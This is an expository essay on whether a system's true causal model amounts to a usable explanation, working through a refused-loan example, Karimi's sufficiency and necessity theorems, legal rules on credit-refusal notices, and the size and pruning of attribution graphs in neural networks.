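# Whether a system's causal graph gives explanations people can use

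## Causal graphs, and what an explanation needs from them

A causal graph is a diagram of a system in which the nodes are variables and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Researchers use these graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed a variable, such as a dose, a tax rate or a salary. The graphs also matter to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, because a question like "why did the lender refuse me?" seems to be about causes.

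Researchers disagree about whether a correct causal graph of a system is enough to explain the system to a person who must act on it. Some think it is, since whoever has the true causal model has the explanation. Others expect a further interpretability stage, in which somebody shrinks the graph, names its nodes and selects what to tell the person. They point out that a correct graph can be too large to read, can contain variables that mean nothing to a person, and can leave that person with no action to take. The disagreement is easier to follow in a case small enough to work by hand.

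### A refused loan

Take a lender that looks at an applicant's income and savings. Age affects income, income affects savings, and income and savings together decide the loan. The causal graph has four nodes and four arrows:

age → income, income → savings, income → loan, savings → loan

For one particular applicant, with money in thousands, the equations behind the arrows are:

- income = 20 + 0.5 × age + 5
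- savings = 0.5 × income + 5
- score = income + 2 × savings, and the lender approves at 120 or more

The applicant is 30, so income is 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 and savings are 20 + 5 = 25. The score is 40 + 50 = 90, so the lender refuses.

The 5 at the end of the income and savings equations is specific to this applicant and differs for others. It represents background factors, which affect the variable but have no node of their own. These might include a well-paid trade or a rent-free room. The graph, the equations and the probabilities of the background factors together make up a structural causal model, or SCM. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, writes it as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩, where U is the set of background factors, V the variables in the graph, F the equations and P(U) the probabilities.

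An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If a relative's gift brings the applicant's savings to 35, the savings equation no longer applies and the arrow from income to savings disappears. Income stays at 40, and the score becomes 40 + 70 = 110. By contrast, an applicant who already has savings of 35 probably has a higher income too, because savings usually come from income.

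A counterfactual is what would have happened in this same case had some variable been different. For example, we might ask whether the lender would have approved this applicant at the age of 40. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) lay out the standard three-step calculation in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. The first step is to work out the background factors from the facts. Subtracting 20 and half the applicant's age of 30 from the income of 40 leaves 5, and subtracting half the income from the savings of 25 also leaves 5. The second step is to change the age to 40, and the third is to run the equations again with the same background factors. Income comes to 45, savings to 27.5 and the score to 100, so the lender would still have refused.

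Those fives are a small example of a latent variable, which people infer or learn from data instead of measuring directly. Their size can be found by subtraction, but subtraction doesn't show whether the savings term represents thrift or an inheritance.

### What the equations add to the graph

A reader can learn a lot from the loan graph without any numbers. Age affects the loan decision only through income. No arrow runs from age to the decision, so two applicants with the same income and savings get the same answer whatever their ages. This is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses age directly. The graph also shows that a gift to an applicant's savings account doesn't change their income.

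Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a graph this way in a simulated hospital, where a model predicts which patients will return within 30 days. Age affects readmission directly, through laboratory results and through the type of insurance, and the researchers count only the laboratory route as legitimate. One of their methods used the graph but none of the numbers in the equations. It dropped the variables on the illegitimate routes and scored best of the methods compared on fairness, privacy and explainability. This result comes from one simulated system, built to make the point. Their measure of explainability is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from causally justified variables, so a model could score perfectly even if no patient could understand it.

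The graph doesn't show the size or sign of an effect. The arrow from income to savings would look the same if people with higher incomes saved less. We also can't predict the outcome of a change from the arrows alone. Suppose we replace the savings equation with savings = 0.1 × income + 21. The graph and the applicant's savings of 25 stay the same. If income is then set to 60, the original equation gives savings of 35 and a score of 130, and the lender approves. The replacement gives savings of only 27 and a score of 114, and the lender refuses.

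One might hope that enough data would fix the equations. Karimi and colleagues show that it need not, with two SCMs that share a graph over three variables, X1, X2 and X3. X1 is 0 or 1, and X2 can be 1 only if X1 is. A background factor U, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K, helps to set X3:

- When X1 and X2 differ, X3 copies X2 if U is 0 and copies X1 otherwise. Both models have this rule.
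- When X1 and X2 are equal, X3 is U in one model and K − U in the other.

Because U and K − U have the same distribution, no survey or randomised experiment can distinguish the models. But if X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 0 in a particular case, U must have been 0 in both models. Had X1 been 0, X2 would also have been 0, but X3 would have been 0 in one model and K in the other. Guaranteeing an individual that an action will reverse a decision therefore generally requires knowing the true equations, unless the action doesn't affect other variables.

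The example is contrived, and its problem does not arise in the loan equations, where the background factors are added to the other terms and can be recovered by subtraction. But this additive form is an assumption that data cannot generally confirm.

Even without a fully specified SCM, an analyst with the graph and records of many applicants can estimate the average effect of a change on people who resemble a given applicant. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) likewise requires the full SCM for advice tailored to an individual, but only the graph and the assumption of no hidden common causes for advice to a subgroup. "A raise usually lifts the savings of people like you" is a weaker statement than a counterfactual about one applicant, but it may be enough to plan on.

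All of this assumes that the graph is known, which it may not be. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom the data cannot establish whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The least demanding remedy under either graph fails under the other, while a slightly more demanding one, changing both savings and debt, works under both. The paper treats uncertainty about the arrows separately from uncertainty about the equations, and an explainer can face either. The dispute over explanation assumes that both the arrows and the equations are correct.

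### The world and the model

The arrows in the loan graph describe two systems. The arrows from age to income and from income to savings describe the world, where people earn and save as they get older. The arrows into the loan describe the lender's decision rule, which might be three lines of arithmetic or a large AI model. The lender's software reads income and savings as two separate numbers, and nothing in it connects one to the other.

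There are two correct answers to how much income counts. In the lender's rule, an extra thousand of income adds 1 point to the score. In the joined graph it adds 2, because half of the extra thousand goes into savings and the rule counts savings double. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example where this difference would matter to a real person. Their applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and fails a similar rule. Under the rule alone, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000, but $85,000 is enough if people save 30% of what they earn.

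Explanations of AI systems usually concern the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the confusions that follow, such as correctly identifying a cause inside the model and then presenting it as a cause in the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue from two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of system to explain depends on who is asking. They split the credit for a prediction among the input variables using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. One version credits only variables that the model uses, while the other spreads credit over correlated variables, including ones the model never uses, much as age would earn credit in the loan example.

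In a test on loan applications, researchers took the variables each version ranked highest and reset them one at a time to the average. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that kept to the model. The result reversed in gene data from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. There, spreading the credit among correlated variables recovered more of the genes that mattered. The better choice therefore depends on whether someone wants to understand the model, as a refused loan applicant does, or the cells behind the data, as a biologist does. The loan test only changed numbers in a file, so it did not show how a real change in an applicant's income would affect their savings.

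An explanation can also follow the model too closely. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit-risk system that combines several models. In its ranking of 17 variables, the loan's interest rate came twelfth and a record of past default sixteenth. Both had already shaped the loan grade, an internal rating that ranked second, so they added little once the system had the grade. A refusal notice that left them out could be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

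The two systems also differ in how people get the graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a neural network is itself an SCM. Its variables are the network's activations, the numbers its units compute, and its causal graph is the computation graph. Engineers who have the network have that exact graph and can intervene on any node, but they lack names for most of the nodes. A graph of the world is roughly the opposite. Its nodes have familiar names, such as income and savings, but somebody had to infer or assume its arrows. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) combines the two. In its framework, named concepts affect one another in the world, data features feed the model's prediction, and one can intervene only on the concepts.

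### What makes an explanation usable

An explanation is usable if it lets the person who receives it predict, choose, correct or contest something better than they could without it. Faithfulness is a separate property, which measures how well an explanation matches what the system does. A complete printout of a lender's code is perfectly faithful, but it would not help most applicants do any of these things.

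A person can use an explanation only if they can take it in, its terms mean something to them, and it is relevant to a choice they can make.

A European court case was largely about the need for explanations that people can understand. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A Vienna court asked an expert what the firm had to disclose. The expert's minimum included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. That comes close to disclosing the scoring model's equations. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed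 description of every step would be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending in the United States, similarly advises in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

A short list of reasons can still be hard to understand. Under the same CFPB guidance, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It must name "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with credit. Such a notice gives a few nodes of the graph without arrows or the signs of their effects. Nodes that are not everyday things are even harder to understand. Karimi argues that explanations have to get the causal model right, but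 accepts that a perfect SCM of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts people use.

Whether an explanation is relevant to a choice depends on who receives it. In the loan example, age is a true cause of the refusal, but the applicant can't change it. Income and savings are more promising things to work on. For an applicant who suspects age discrimination, the most useful fact in the graph may instead be that no arrow runs from age to the decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* acknowledges that advice on how to improve is not enough for someone who would rather contest the decision.

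The Court of Justice of the European Union had contesting decisions in mind when it suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is a counterfactual about the model, which the lender can compute without making the applicant read the rule. For example, if the file had shown savings of 40 instead of 25, the score would have been 120 and the loan would have been approved. If the file is wrong, the applicant can act on this explanation immediately. If the savings really are 25, the applicant knows the size of the gap but still has to find a way to close it.

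## The case that the true causal model is the explanation

An applicant who wants to raise a score from 90 to 120 is asking a causal question, namely what would happen if they saved or earned more. An applicant who suspects age discrimination and an engineer looking for a fault in the lender's software are also asking about causes. The view that the true causal model is the explanation starts from this observation. If people who ask for explanations are asking about causes, then whoever has the system's SCM can work out every answer, and any explanation that conflicts with the SCM is wrong.

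Treating the true causal model as the explanation would give researchers a way to settle disputes between explanation tools. For example, one tool might attribute a refusal mostly to income and another mostly to savings. Karimi observes that explainable AI has so many competing methods that researchers now rely on surveys of surveys, and that many researchers attribute the disagreement to the lack of a correct explanation to compare the methods with. Karimi holds that the causal model governing the system is that correct explanation, and that the difficulty is obtaining it.

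The causal view also lets us predict where existing methods will go wrong. LIME, a popular method, explains a single prediction by making small changes to the inputs and fitting a weighted sum to the results. Because it changes each input independently, it may test the model on combinations that rarely occur. Karimi points out that the weights then partly reflect the model's arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic cases. Advice that ignores the effect of income on savings goes wrong for a similar reason.

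### Six questions and a sufficiency theorem

Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. They follow computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from observing, to intervening, to imagining how a case would have gone under different conditions.

| Subject | Questions | What a correct answer has to match in the true SCM |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? | The distribution of the observed variables and the factors behind them |
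| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | The effects of changing inputs or internal parts |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it differ for a different input? | The counterfactual outcome for the same case |

Karimi defines an answer as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true SCM predicts. By the sufficiency theorem, full access to the true SCM is then enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The theorem assumes that the graph has no loops, that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of others, and that the background factors are well defined. The SCM has to cover the world and the AI model together, as the joined loan graph does, because the questions concern both.

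The proof takes the questions in turn, and the loan example is small enough to follow it:

- To get the distribution of the data, take every possible combination of background factors, run the equations on each, and weight the results by the probability of the combination. For the lender, this gives the share of applicants with each combination of age, income, savings and decision.
- The underlying factors are the background factors and the equations, which are already in the SCM. Savings, for example, come from half of income plus a personal term.
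- To see how the model turns inputs into outputs, follow the equations along the arrows. Income enters the score with a weight of 1 and savings with a weight of 2.
- The internal mechanisms need the same treatment, with the internal parts as variables that have their own equations. The lender's rule has only the score in between, whereas a neural network has many layers.
- To explain one decision, work out the applicant's background factors and trace the route from them to the score of 90.
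- To find out how the decision would differ, finish the counterfactual calculation with the changed input.

In symbols, the calculation for the distribution of the data is

P(V) = ∫ ∏ᵢ δ(Vᵢ − fᵢ(pa(Vᵢ), Uᵢ)) P(U) dU

Here pa(Vᵢ) stands for the variables with arrows into Vᵢ, and δ keeps only the values that satisfy the equations.

The steps are sound, but the conclusion mostly follows from the definition, which makes the true SCM the standard of correctness. Someone who has the true SCM can therefore meet that standard. The definition also doesn't mention a person. A list of every multiplication inside a large neural network would be an accurate and complete account of how the network turns inputs into outputs, whereas a note that the applicant's savings were too low would, on a strict reading, be incomplete because it leaves out the rest of the process.

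The theorem also requires the whole SCM, equations included, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that a causal graph alone is the explanation.

Even a correct graph can mislead someone who follows its arrows without running the equations. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker's life, so a reader might conclude that the boulder saved the hiker. But the equations show that the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had stayed where it was. Mueller expects such chains to be common in neural networks, where many neurons jointly influence each node. Someone who explains a network's decision by tracing routes through the graph may therefore get it wrong, unless they also check what would have happened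 otherwise.

### The necessity theorem

Karimi also argues the converse, that a model cannot provide accurate and complete answers to all six questions if it differs from the true SCM in even one equation or in the probabilities of the background factors. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a model provided correct answers to all six. Its difference from the true SCM might appear in the distribution of the data, the results of interventions, or counterfactuals. Wherever it appears, the model provides a wrong answer, which contradicts the supposition.

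Just before the theorem, Karimi assumes that any two different SCMs in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The theorem then follows in one line, because the true SCM's answers are correct by definition.

In defence of the assumption, Karimi considers graphs that fit the same data but disagree about the direction of an arrow. An intervention on one of the variables will show which graph is right. This defence doesn't cover SCMs that share a graph. The earlier pair of models with U and K − U share one, and no experiment can separate them, although a counterfactual question can. Other pairs are harder to separate. Suppose we rewrite the applicant's savings equation as

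savings = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × W

where W is twice the old background term, so it is 10 for this applicant instead of 5. The equation has changed and so have the probabilities of the background factor. Yet every observation, intervention and counterfactual about age, income, savings and the loan comes out as before.

The necessity theorem implies that the rewritten model must get one of the six questions wrong. That can only be the question about underlying factors, and only if 10 counts as a different answer from 5. If so, the theorem holds because of a difference that would not matter to any applicant or auditor. Otherwise, the assumption fails for this pair. This is a small problem for the theorem, since an analyst could rule out such rewrites by fixing the scale of the background factors in advance. But the example shows that the theorem's standard of accuracy is far from anything a person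 would need.

The longer proof in Karimi's appendix goes through the six questions again and supports the somewhat different claim that statistical data alone are not enough. If X and Y are correlated, for instance, Z may cause both, or X may cause Z, which then causes Y. Changing X would change Y only in the second case. This is a good argument for having some causal knowledge, but it doesn't follow that an explainer needs the entire true SCM.

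Suppose an adviser knows the lender's rule exactly but believes that income rises by 0.4 for each year of age, when the true figure is 0.5. The adviser would estimate that our applicant would earn 44 at 40, when the right answer is 45. The adviser gets one of the questions wrong, as the theorem requires, but can still tell the applicant correctly that a file showing savings of 40 would have passed. Karimi accepts something close to this, that the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the person's aim, and that correlations may be enough for someone looking for patterns or anomalies who doesn't plan to intervene.

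### The reply that the theorems set an ideal

Karimi anticipates the charge that the theorems are true by definition, and replies that they describe a "normative ideal". Karimi compares this ideal to the Bayes optimal classifier, the rule that would make the fewest possible errors if we knew the true probabilities. Hardly anyone ever has that rule, but researchers can understand their classifiers as approximations to it. Explanation methods would likewise approximate the true SCM.

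The true causal model is hard to find. An unmeasured common cause can produce a false arrow in the graph. The data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited data may fit several graphs. Karimi grants that looking for the true model swaps one difficult problem for another, but would rather researchers work on that problem openly than invent more methods they have no rigorous way to judge.

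However, the two ideals differ in an important way. We can count a classifier's errors without knowing the Bayes optimal classifier, and a proof then shows that no other rule makes fewer errors than the optimal one. Karimi measures explanations by their agreement with the true SCM, so no other explanation can score higher. An independent measure might be how often readers correctly predict the next decision, or how often they choose an action that works. The theorems give no reason to expect that readers with the full SCM would do best on such a measure, so this would have to be tested in experiments with people.

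The true SCM can settle whether an explanation is faithful. If two tools give conflicting accounts of a refusal, it shows which of them is false. That would be real progress on the problem Karimi starts from, though other researchers think the field's main problem is a different one. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations rarely influence real work, and that people often generate them and then discard them. It attributes this to the lack of established methods for building explanations into systems in which people make decisions. An explanation that agreed perfectly with the true SCM could still be discarded.

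### Is explainability built in?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) go further than Karimi. In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, they write that explainability "comes pre-packaged with the causal framework", because a causal model quantifies what each input contributes to the output and can support advice on how to get a better result. This is plausible when the inputs are things like income and savings. For large AI models, they list an obstacle, "concept superposition", in which one internal representation mixes several meanings. Quantifying the contribution of such a mixture would not tell a person much.

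Binkyte and colleagues (2026) call causal models "inherently explainable" and include explainability among the scores in their hospital simulation. They calculate it by setting two inputs, the insurance type and a measurement artefact that differs between hospitals, to their average values for everyone and measuring how much of the variation in predictions remains. The score usefully identified a flaw in a method that penalised unequal predictions for different age groups. That method scored badly because it had come to depend on the artefact, which has no effect on readmission.

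But no reader takes part in the measurement. A one-line rule that predicted readmission from insurance type alone would score 0, although any patient could understand it. The score also doesn't consistently reward reliance on causes. In the simulated hospital, insurance affects readmission with the same coefficient as the laboratory results, 1.5, yet relying on it lowers the score. A high score therefore means that a model relies on the inputs the researchers consider legitimate.

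Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours the causal model by design, that the model's perfect score is trivial, and that a sound evaluation would require studies with people. The simulation therefore does not support their claim that causal models are inherently explainable.

*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 publications and gives one strand the heading "Accessing the causal model is explaining". Researchers in this strand hold that a model built on a causal structure is inherently interpretable because people can be shown its workings, for instance as a graph.

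Some systems in the review make this sound reasonable. One grades pelvic fractures from CT scans. A neural network extracts variables from the images, and a Bayesian network (a graph of variables with probabilities attached) combines them with the patient's age. The result includes the location and type of the fracture. Another traces a manufacturing fault to the variable that went wrong, which points engineers to a repair. A third, Outcome Explorer, lets people set the inputs of a causal graph and see how the outcome changes.

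In several of the systems, however, experts chose the nodes and arrows before anyone fitted the parameters to data. They included only variables that their colleagues already had words for. A graph built this way may well be easy to use, but much of that is due to the experts' choices.

Carloni and colleagues favour the view that causality is the foundation for explanation, but they accept that a causal model with hundreds of variables would be hard to interpret because its graph would contain too much information. They rightly add that decision trees with hundreds of nodes have the same problem, but this means that a causal graph is no more inherently readable than a decision tree.

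### The opposing argument

The argument for a further interpretability stage can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation is usable only if its receiver can take it in, its terms mean something to them, and it is relevant to a choice they can make.
2. A causal graph can be correct and still fail on any of these counts.
3. So the correctness of a graph doesn't guarantee a usable explanation.
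4. When a correct graph fails, finding out more about what causes what will not by itself repair it. Somebody has to shrink the graph, name its nodes or select what to tell the person.

Conclusion: having the true causal model is not, in general, the same as having the explanation.

Small changes to the loan example are enough to support the second premise. We could replace the savings node with a node for every deposit and withdrawal over ten years. Each arrow would be correct, but few applicants would read the whole graph. We could also rename income and savings V2 and V3. Every calculation would stay the same, but the resulting graph would be meaningless to the applicant. If the lender instead decided by age alone, the graph would have one arrow and two plain names, but a 30-year-old applicant could only use it to contest the rule.

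Each of these systems has a true SCM that gives accurate and complete answers to all six of Karimi's questions. The sufficiency theorem is therefore compatible with the argument that answers can be accurate and complete in this sense without being an explanation for a person.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. A defender of the causal view can reply that shrinking a graph is itself causal work, since the smaller graph should still give the right results for interventions, which is the aim of causal abstraction. But some of the information has to come from outside the SCM. An SCM allows an intervention on age as readily as one on savings, so somebody must list what applicants can change. LEWIS, one of the advice systems that Carloni and colleagues review, searches only among variables that somebody has already marked as actionable. The equations also don't include the names that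 applicants use for things.

The conclusion is also limited to what a correct graph guarantees, so some correct graphs may need almost no further work. The original loan graph has four nodes with familiar names, perhaps because whoever drew it had already done the naming and selecting.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Researchers were making this argument long before the current debate. In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) experimented with using causal relationships in programs that advise doctors, so that explanations would suit different kinds of user. They concluded that such a program needs information about what is complex and what is important, and that information about causal mechanisms also strengthens the explanations.

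In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe also say that a good explanation helps developers find errors, assures users that the reasoning is logical, may persuade them to accept unexpected advice, and teaches them things they don't know. A developer looking for an error may want every step of the reasoning, but a doctor with a patient waiting probably doesn't.

Lacave and Díez (2002) write in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* that "explanation always means explaining something to somebody." They distinguish description, which displays what is in a model, from comprehension, which requires the user to understand what the model implies, such as how each symptom affects a diagnosis. By this standard, printing the graph is only description. They consider explanation methods even more necessary for Bayesian networks than for older expert systems,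 because the older systems tried to imitate human reasoning, whereas Bayesian networks follow the rules of probability.

Lacave and Díez also give the causal view some support. They say users find causal models easier to understand than other models because people tend to interpret events in terms of causes and effects. This claim is about what makes explaining easier, and their review also examines the methods that users of causal networks still need.

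Biologists draw a similar distinction. *Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* (2023) treats interpretability as a goal for a causal model of a cell, in addition to good predictions in new conditions. It counts a model as interpretable when its operations correspond to known processes and its values to known, measurable quantities, such as the concentration of a molecule. A model could presumably predict the result of every experiment and still contain values that no biologist could identify.

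Neural networks are the clearest modern case. Mueller calls them "*complete* causal graphs", but devotes much of the paper to the work that remains. For example, Pythia 70M, a small language model, can continue a numbered list, and earlier researchers had extracted the part of its graph responsible for this ability. The extracted graph contained a node that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no arrows led into that node, so the graph did not show where the ability came from.

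Mueller traced the node's own causes and found that nodes detecting particular numbers feed nodes detecting lists of numbers, which feed nodes detecting increasing sequences. Mueller had to label the nodes by hand. Some of the other causes were nodes that are active inside citations containing numbers. These may only have reflected the large number of citations in the sample of text, and Mueller was unsure whether they were useful. The complete graph doesn't determine how many of the node's causes to include. Including all of them would make the graph too long to interpret, but leaving them all out would hide how the network builds up its representation of a sequence.

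### How much Karimi concedes

Karimi agrees with a good deal of this. Karimi praises mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, as successful and exact causal discovery, but adds that tracking billions of nodes "does not scale to human comprehension". Karimi similarly concedes that a perfect SCM of pixels still needs translating. Karimi considers an exhaustive model of the world "neither feasible nor desirable" for most tasks and argues that explanations should concentrate on causes that the user can understand and act on.

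Karimi therefore recommends a research programme with two parts. "Relation discovery" is the search for the arrows in the causal graph. "Concept discovery" is the search for variables that mean something to the person receiving the explanation, at a level of detail they can use. Concept discovery covers much of what the other side calls the interpretability stage.

So the two sides partly disagree about a label. When somebody translates a pixel model into shapes and objects, the result can be another causal model, and Karimi can call this smaller model the explanation. But one system may have many correct causal models, with different variables and levels of detail, and Karimi recognises that no single division into variables is correct for every purpose. We must then choose between the correct models on some basis other than causal truth, and Karimi proposes the person's understanding and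 goals. The definition of an accurate and complete answer includes neither, so we cannot use the theorems to tell which of the correct models would explain the system to anyone.

Karimi also discusses the more radical doubt that an SCM may be the wrong form for human explanations. People understand physical events through objects, forces and properties such as friction. They ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express in an SCM because its list of variables is fixed. Karimi suggests adding layers of abstraction that match how people organise their knowledge, but leaves open whether explainable AI will need different tools, perhaps from cognitive science. Even with the small loan graph, an applicant might ask whether a reasonable lender would have refused them, and the graph has no node for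 that.

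## Why a large causal graph is hard to read

The loan graph is easy to read partly because only two routes lead from income to the loan, one direct and one through savings. In larger graphs, the number of routes can grow much faster than the number of nodes.

Suppose a graph has one input, one output and five layers of 10 nodes between them, with an arrow from every node to every node in the next layer. It has 52 nodes and 420 arrows, which would fit on a large sheet of paper. A route from the input to the output goes through one of the 10 nodes in each layer, so there are 10⁵ = 100,000 routes. A sixth layer would add only 10 nodes and 100 arrows, but it would increase the number of routes to a million.

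A computer can find the input's total effect without listing the routes. If every effect is a simple multiple, as in the loan equations, the effect along a route is the product of the weights on its arrows, and the total is the sum over all routes. For income and the loan score, that is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. In the layered graph, working forward one layer at a time takes one multiplication per arrow, or 420 in all. Understanding how the effect comes about is harder. If the routes contribute about equally, a thousand of them make up only about 1% of the total, so a short list of routes would leave out almost all of it.

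### A graph of a single output

A causal graph of something in the world can have more than 100 nodes, as a map of the causes of obesity does, but the causal graphs of neural networks are far larger. Engineers already have a network's complete causal graph, because fixed arithmetic determines each unit's value from the units before it. A lack of causal knowledge therefore can't be why the network is hard to explain.

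Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make the task smaller by explaining one output at a time. They build an attribution graph, which contains the features that contributed to that output, in four steps:

1. They replace the nodes. In their view a network's own neurons often mix unrelated concepts, so they train a substitute for some of its layers. The substitute has millions of features, but only a few are active at any time.
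2. They fix one prompt. They freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. On this prompt, the substitute then gives exactly the original output.
3. They draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next words. The weight on an arrow is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. The weights on the arrows into a feature add up to the input it receives.
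4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.

The influence score takes every route into account. The researchers ignore the signs of the weights, rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. Then A² contains the influence along routes of two arrows, A³ along routes of three, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

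where I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains.

Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues consider this too much to interpret at once.

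Harsher pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt that calls for an acronym, the lightest setting left 236 nodes, the default 55 and the harshest 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. A person could read the 27-node graph, but it would leave about two-fifths of that input unexplained.

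A graph can also omit the one step a reader wants to know about. In another example, a model was asked which year the Second World War ended, and correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. That step depended on the attention pattern, which the method freezes, so pruning the graph less would not reveal it.

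Causal graphs for image generators are similar in size. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps. Each of their graphs explains the activity of one feature at one position and one step, not the whole picture. For features that process the image, the median graph began with 10,356 nodes. Merging nodes that differed only in position left 900, and pruning left 310, with about 16,000 arrows. For features that process the prompt, the corresponding medians were 4,092, 1,010 and 493 nodes, with about 61,000 arrows after pruning.

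The prompt graphs were smaller before pruning but larger after it, because their influence was spread more evenly across nodes. Pruning works well only when a few nodes carry most of the influence. More computation doesn't solve the problem either. When Mazur and colleagues tripled the computing budget for each graph, the average number of nodes after pruning rose from 317 to 652, while the graphs' rank correlation with the effects of actually removing features rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

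### Why arrows do not always chain

A reader faced with hundreds of nodes may pick out one route and assume that its first node brings about its last. This can be wrong even if every arrow is correct, because the last node may not depend on the first, just as the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder. The last event does depend on the first in other cases, such as when a billiard ball hits a second ball, which sinks a third.

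Mueller distinguishes the two cases with conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. An outcome C depends on A by way of B if there are values for which:

- A = a₁ leads to B = b₁, and B = b₁ leads to C = c₁
- A = a₂ leads to B = b₂, and A = a₂ and B = b₂ together lead to C = c₂
- c₁ and c₂ are different

For the billiard balls, a₁ is a hit and a₂ is a miss. The third ball sinks after a hit and stays on the table after a miss, so the outcomes differ. For the hiker, a₁ is a rolling boulder and a₂ is no boulder. The hiker ducks and lives if there is a boulder, and stays upright and lives if there isn't, so the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

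The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose a lender who values thrift scores applicants by 2 × savings − income, with both amounts in thousands. The causal graph is the same as before. Someone who followed only the path from income through savings to the score would advise the applicant to earn more. But each extra thousand of income adds 0.5 to savings, which raises the score by 1, and also lowers the score by 1 directly, so the applicant's score stays at 10 whatever they earn.

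The influence score ignores signs, so it would not show this cancellation, and income would appear important even though changing it has no effect on the result. The score is still a useful guide in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the change in another, the rank correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. Their graphs predicted effects a few layers away reasonably well, but were much worse for effects many layers away.

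When B depends on A and C depends on B, another set of conditions guarantees that C depends on A. A must be able to produce every value of B, and every route from A to C must go through B. Mueller expects networks to violate both conditions most of the time. Many neurons jointly set B, so A alone can rarely determine its value, and each extra layer multiplies the routes that avoid B.

The routes come together in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. But we would have to treat the whole stream as a single node, which would be hard to interpret because it combines everything the network has computed so far. Mueller therefore advises researchers to read each arrow as a purely local effect unless they have reason to think the effect carries through to later nodes.

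### Causes that single tests miss

Researchers often test whether a node matters by switching it off or replacing its value and checking whether the output changes. This test can miss real causes. Mueller borrows another of Hall's examples, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. Someone who removed one rock at a time would see the bottle break each time and conclude that neither rock mattered.

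Two neurons in a network might each be able to push a third close to its maximum. Switching off only one of them would barely change the third, so a researcher who keeps only nodes with large effects would discard both.

Another problem is that one cause can be a backup for another. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, Billy's does nothing, although it would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Language models contain similar backup components, which take over when researchers disable the ones normally responsible for a task. A single test finds the normal component, but researchers can detect the backup only after they disable the normal one.

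When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found backup causes in language models, but not simultaneous causes that were each sufficient for the effect. Mueller acknowledges that when several causes in a network produce one effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. We don't know how often testing one cause at a time misses simultaneous causes.

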